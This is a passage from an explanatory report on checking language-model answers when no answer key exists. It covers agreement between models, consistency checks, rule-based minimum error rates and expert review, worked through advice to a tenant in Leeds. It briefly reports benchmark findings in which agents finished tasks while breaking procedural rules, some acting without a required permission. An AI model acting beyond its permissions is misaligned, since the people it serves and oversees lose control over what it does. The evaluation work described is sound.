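*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) treats disagreement as a strong reason to look more closely and agreement as weak evidence of correctness. Accuracy estimates based on agreement are likely to be too high. Spencer (2006) similarly concluded that estimates of juries' accuracy based on how often judges agree with them tend to be too high.

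Comparing models works best for catching errors that only one model makes, such as a mistake about a particular court form. It is likely to miss popular misconceptions. For example, if online advice about broken boilers is mostly American, several models might all wrongly tell a tenant in Leeds to withhold the rent.

### Logical checks across related questions

Some errors show up when a model's answers to different questions can't all be true. Fluri and colleagues built checks for such contradictions in tasks where nobody knows the right answer. For example, the number of people who have climbed Everest by 2032 can't be lower than the number by 2028. If a model forecasts a decrease, at least one of its forecasts is wrong, even if it repeats both in every run.

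GPT-4, then a new model, strongly violated rules like this in 16% of the forecasting tests. It also gave clearly incompatible probabilities to an event and its opposite in 11% of tests. In a separate test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether suspects should get bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail at first but granted it when the researchers made the suspect's criminal record worse.

Models from 2026 pass some of these checks easily but still fail others. *Seeking in Space* (2026) tested models on linked questions about the layout of a scene. Commercial models almost never contradicted their own distance estimates when asked to compare two distances. But on questions that swapped the viewpoint with the object it faced, their answers were incompatible in 10% to 37% of cases.

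Checking a model's answers for contradictions doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it misses wrong answers that are consistent with each other. Gorbett's team asked models about pairs of opposite statements, such as a claim that 61 is less than 72 and a claim that it is more. A model that accepts both has made an error, but a model that accepts only the false one is as consistent as a correct model. After the team adjusted for the models' tendency to say yes, two models that accepted the same false statement also both accepted the true one in 30% to 78% of cases, depending on the dataset, and the check missed the other shared errors.

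Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, found that models with fewer consistency violations generally made more accurate forecasts. The correlation was above 0.9 for some checks, but other checks were almost uninformative. Adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent with one another didn't make them more accurate.

*Time as Structure* (2026) found something similar in seven legal cases about deadlines. When GPT-5.4 answered six related questions separately, its answers conflicted in four cases. When it answered them all in one request, none conflicted, but it got four verdicts right instead of five. Seven cases are too few to establish a loss of accuracy, but they show that answers can be consistent and still wrong. Related questions should therefore go in separate conversations, so that the model can't adjust its answers to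 match each other.

These checks are less reliable on free text. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports about 560,000 automated tests on three older models and a manual review of 937 apparent violations, of which only about 60% were real faults. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) explains that rewording an input can accidentally change its meaning, that two different outputs may both be acceptable, and that the score used to compare outputs effectively becomes part of the standard.

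For the tenant, a researcher could vary how long the boiler has been broken. If the model recommends withholding rent after one week, it shouldn't recommend against withholding rent after two months with everything else the same, because a longer delay only strengthens the tenant's case. But a model that always tells tenants in England to withhold rent would pass this check.

### Rules that every acceptable output must satisfy

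An organization can often list things that every acceptable output must contain or avoid, even if it can't list the acceptable outputs. The charity in Leeds requires a warning about eviction, and it could also forbid advice to withhold rent. The share of runs that break at least one of these rules is a minimum error rate. Unlike the minimum based on spread, it includes errors that every run repeats, so it would be 100% if all ten replies told a tenant to withhold rent.

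The two kinds of evidence can be combined. To get the minimum error rate, we discard the runs that break a rule, add up the sizes of the k largest remaining groups, and subtract their share of the original runs from 1. Suppose the tenant with the original ten replies lives in Leeds, and at most two recommendations are acceptable. The rule against withholding removes the group of three, leaving groups of five and two, so the minimum error rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3.

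For agents, checking runs against procedural rules can reveal failures that a check of the final result misses. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tested agents that act on behalf of medical patients. Of 921 runs that achieved every required outcome, 254 broke a procedural rule. In 164 of those runs, the agent lacked a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases, but 36% of its completed runs broke a rule.

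Rules miss whatever their authors didn't think to include, and lists of forbidden actions miss more than most. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), agents worked with business software under explicit restrictions. Of the 876 failed runs on the restricted tasks, 644 broke no restriction and failed because some other required part of the task was missing or wrong. A useful set of rules therefore has to include requirements as well as prohibitions.

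The rules also need to matter. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a perfect score on customer-service tasks, and found at least one procedural violation in 48 of them. One frequent violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. This may be worth fixing, but counting it as a failure would make the minimum error rate meaningless for most purposes.

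Judges are still unreliable when the rules they apply are vague. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's published rules for its models. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of them, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Depending on the pair, two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses. A specific rule such as "mentions that the landlord can evict a tenant for not paying" is much easier to apply than "is responsible".

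### Expert review of the most common answer

An expert can catch systematic errors that break no written rule. If replies that give the same answer are grouped, the expert can judge one reply from the largest group for each task, and that judgment applies to every run in the group. With 100 tasks and ten runs of each, the expert reads 100 replies instead of 1,000. For some groups, it is worth reading two or three replies to check that they give the same answer.

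There is little direct evidence on how well this works. The closest comes from Gorbett's team, who trained a classifier on labeled examples to rank claims that two models both accepted by how likely they were to be false. Within a dataset, 31% to 48% of the top-ranked 10% were false, compared with 5% to 18% of randomly chosen claims. The ranking was much less accurate on new datasets, where its AUROC fell from 0.82 to about 0.65. A charity with no labeled advice would therefore do better to start with a random sample.

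That sample should include tasks on which all the runs agree. Answers that vary a lot between runs are more likely to be wrong, but sending the expert only those tasks would have missed most of the errors in the finance study. In that study, 6% of the consistent answers were wrong. At that rate, a random sample of 50 consistent answers would have about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova also recommend labeling a small sample before trusting consistency in a new field.

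Experts make mistakes and disagree. According to *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025), the experts who judged chatbot answers for one widely used comparison agreed about 80% of the time, a typical rate even in medicine. A second expert can show which judgments are disputed, but can't reveal an error that the whole profession makes.

The question experts are asked also matters. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) studied rating tasks in which more than one rating could be reasonable. When raters had to choose just one, the model judge that seemed best could be among the worst once the scoring allowed for several. For advice, it is therefore better to ask "Would this be acceptable for a tenant in Leeds?" than "Is this the best answer?"

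An expert who reviews only the most common answer would miss rare but dangerous advice. In the tenant's original ten replies, the largest group recommends paying the rent and complaining, which is sound advice in England, but three replies recommend withholding the rent. The expert should also read at least one reply from each smaller group.

### Using the checks together

Suppose a tenant in Leeds gets ten new replies, eight recommending withholding the rent and two recommending paying and complaining. The charity could check them as follows:

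1. **Set the standard before reading the replies.** The charity writes down its equivalence criterion, the rules that every acceptable reply must satisfy, and the largest number of recommendations that could be acceptable. It decides that there are at most two.
2. **Measure the spread.** The disagreement rate is 16 of 45 pairs, or 0.36. The replies contain only two recommendations, and both could be acceptable, so the minimum error rate is zero.
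3. **Inspect the largest group.** A housing adviser reads three of the eight replies without being told how common the advice is, and says whether it is acceptable. The adviser also reads one of the other two replies.
4. **Test the replies against the partial standard.** The charity applies its rules to all ten replies. Eight break the rule against withholding rent, which raises the minimum error rate to 0.8.
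5. **Look for errors that the rules don't cover.** If the most common advice passes, the charity asks the model related questions in separate conversations and puts the original question to a model from another company. The adviser reviews any contradiction or disagreement.

These replies vary less than the tenant's original ten, which had a disagreement rate of 0.69, but far more of them are dangerous. A tenant who reran the model and followed the majority would stop paying the rent. If the charity had sent the adviser only the tasks with the highest disagreement rates, the adviser might never have checked this one.
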